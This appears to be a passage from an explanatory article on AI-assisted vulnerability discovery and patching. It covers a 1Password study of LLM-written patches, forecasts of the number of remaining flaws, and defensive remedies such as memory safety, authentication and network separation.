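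Few of these flaws lead to a known attack. Krebs reports that about 95,000 flaws in all makers' products received CVE identifiers in 2026 up to early November, while the US government added 217 to its list of flaws that attackers have used. In September, Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". His view may be too reassuring, since nobody knows which flaws attackers would have used if the makers had not fixed them.

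The list also suggests that repair matters most in network appliances and remote-management tools, which account for 44% of the flaws that attackers used. Fixing a thousand Windows flaws a month therefore does little to protect a company with a neglected firewall.

### 1Password's test of AI-written patches

If people are too slow to repair so many flaws, models might write the patches too. The password-manager company 1Password tested this in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), using ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in open-source programs, including Linux and Chrome. Fixing each flaw required changes in several parts of the program. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the paper, told Bressers in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that the team chose flaws less than two months old so that the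 models would not simply remember the real fixes.

Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, with instructions of varying accuracy. The researchers discarded 400 of the resulting 6,480 patches because the model had searched for the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without materially changing what the program did or adding a new weakness. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed something else, for example by rejecting legitimate input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected more than 67% to succeed fully.

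More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known route to an unsafe part of the program without making that part safe, so an attacker might find another route.

Even with a correct account of the flaw and how to fix it, only 31% of patches succeeded fully, but that was about twice the 15% that did when the account was wrong. A program's own designers are most likely to supply a correct account, which is another benefit of having them available.

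An attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's. At the overall success rate, a good patch would cost about $8 to $11, which is trivial for a software maker. These figures exclude the work of telling good patches from bad ones, which matters more than the price. Attackers can check their results more easily, because an exploit either gains access or does not. A patch has to stop every harmful input and still accept every legitimate one. A patch to the door controller may reject one malformed message but miss a similar one, or it may reject too many messages and lock staff out.

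The 6,080 patches cover only six flaws, and success rates varied considerably among them, so a seventh could have changed the average. The researchers deliberately chose difficult repairs, and models would probably do better on simpler ones, such as adding a missing length check. Critics also suggested that the study's default settings and cost limits had held the models back, which 1Password accepts as a question for further work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. People also write incomplete fixes, as the reopening of the PHP flaw in November showed.

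### Forecasts for the long run

In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET suggests that discoveries of flaws could peak and then fall, though he admits this may be misplaced optimism. He reasons that the software of the past 30 years contains a vast but limited number of flaws, which AI might eventually work through, and that developers can also use AI to check new programs before release. Anthropic likewise expects software to be much safer in the end.

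The discovery of flaws shows little sign of peaking yet. Anscombe reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. They found about 600 after organising the models' work better, and about 1,000 after training the models on the characteristics of known flaws. By then they were finding flaws faster than they could investigate and report them.

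Comparing two teams' discoveries would give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

As a hypothetical example, if 400 of the 479 flaws from Mythos were also among the students' 600, the estimated total would be about 720, and Linux would have few flaws left that those methods could find. If only 50 were the same, the estimate would be about 5,700. The formula gives too low a total when both teams find the same easy flaws. Unless the real overlap is known, a large number of discoveries could mean either that few flaws remain or that thousands do.

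The more pessimistic forecast is that new code and unpatched equipment will keep attackers ahead. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations warned in an open letter that the time available for patching was shrinking, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). Some signatories sell security tools and may benefit from the warning, but they also have good information about what the models can do.

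Which forecast is right for a product depends largely on whether someone maintains it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers remove half of the remaining flaws each year, and new code adds 100. The total falls to 600 after one year and 400 after two, and eventually settles at

100 / 0.5 = 200

If AI coding tools lead the developers to write twice as much code of the same quality, the number of flaws settles at 400 instead. The maintained product can still become much safer without ever running out of flaws. An abandoned product with 1,000 flaws gains no new ones but keeps all the old ones, so it becomes more dangerous as the cost of finding them falls.

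When a maker fixes a flaw in its latest version, the fix may reveal the same flaw in an older version that no longer gets updates, making that version easier to attack. Apple avoided this for some customers in November by also fixing a flaw in iOS 18, according to Krebs. Makers can do this only for versions they still support.

### Remedies that do not depend on secrecy

Some defences reduce the number of flaws or the damage they can do, even if attackers know exactly how the system works.

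| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Most errors in which a program misuses memory | Logic bugs, weak passwords and some crashes | The maker |
| Strong authentication | Commands from people who cannot prove who they are | Flaws an attacker can reach before logging in, and stolen sessions | The maker or the customer, depending on the product |
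| Network separation | Direct access from the internet or from other machines | Attacks through permitted connections, carried-in devices or the firewall itself | Usually the customer |

If the maker rewrote the door controller's firmware in a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, an overlong message would be far less likely to let an attacker take control, though it could still crash the controller. Changing the language would not fix a rule that accepts cards from the wrong year. Rewriting old firmware is also expensive, can introduce new mistakes, and requires a maker still in business.

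Strong authentication would have done more to protect the freezers with default passwords, whatever language their makers had used. For staff accounts, it usually includes a second proof of identity besides the password. It would not have stopped PHP2Shell, which needed no login, or the criminals who stole access tokens from people already signed in.

Network separation limits who can reach a flaw. Microsoft recommends dividing networks into segments because the barriers between them can contain an attacker even when individual machines have flaws. But Stuxnet crossed such a barrier, and attackers often target the firewalls that separate segments.

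Makers can also remove features that few people need, which removes any undiscovered flaws in them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, Anthropic reported in October that it had used Claude to look for opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues. The researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

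A building manager whose controller no longer gets updates cannot rewrite its firmware or remove its unused features. The manager can, however, put the controller on a network that only one well-protected computer can reach. Any flaw in the controller would remain, but to exploit it an attacker would first have to break into that computer or get physical access to the controller's wiring.
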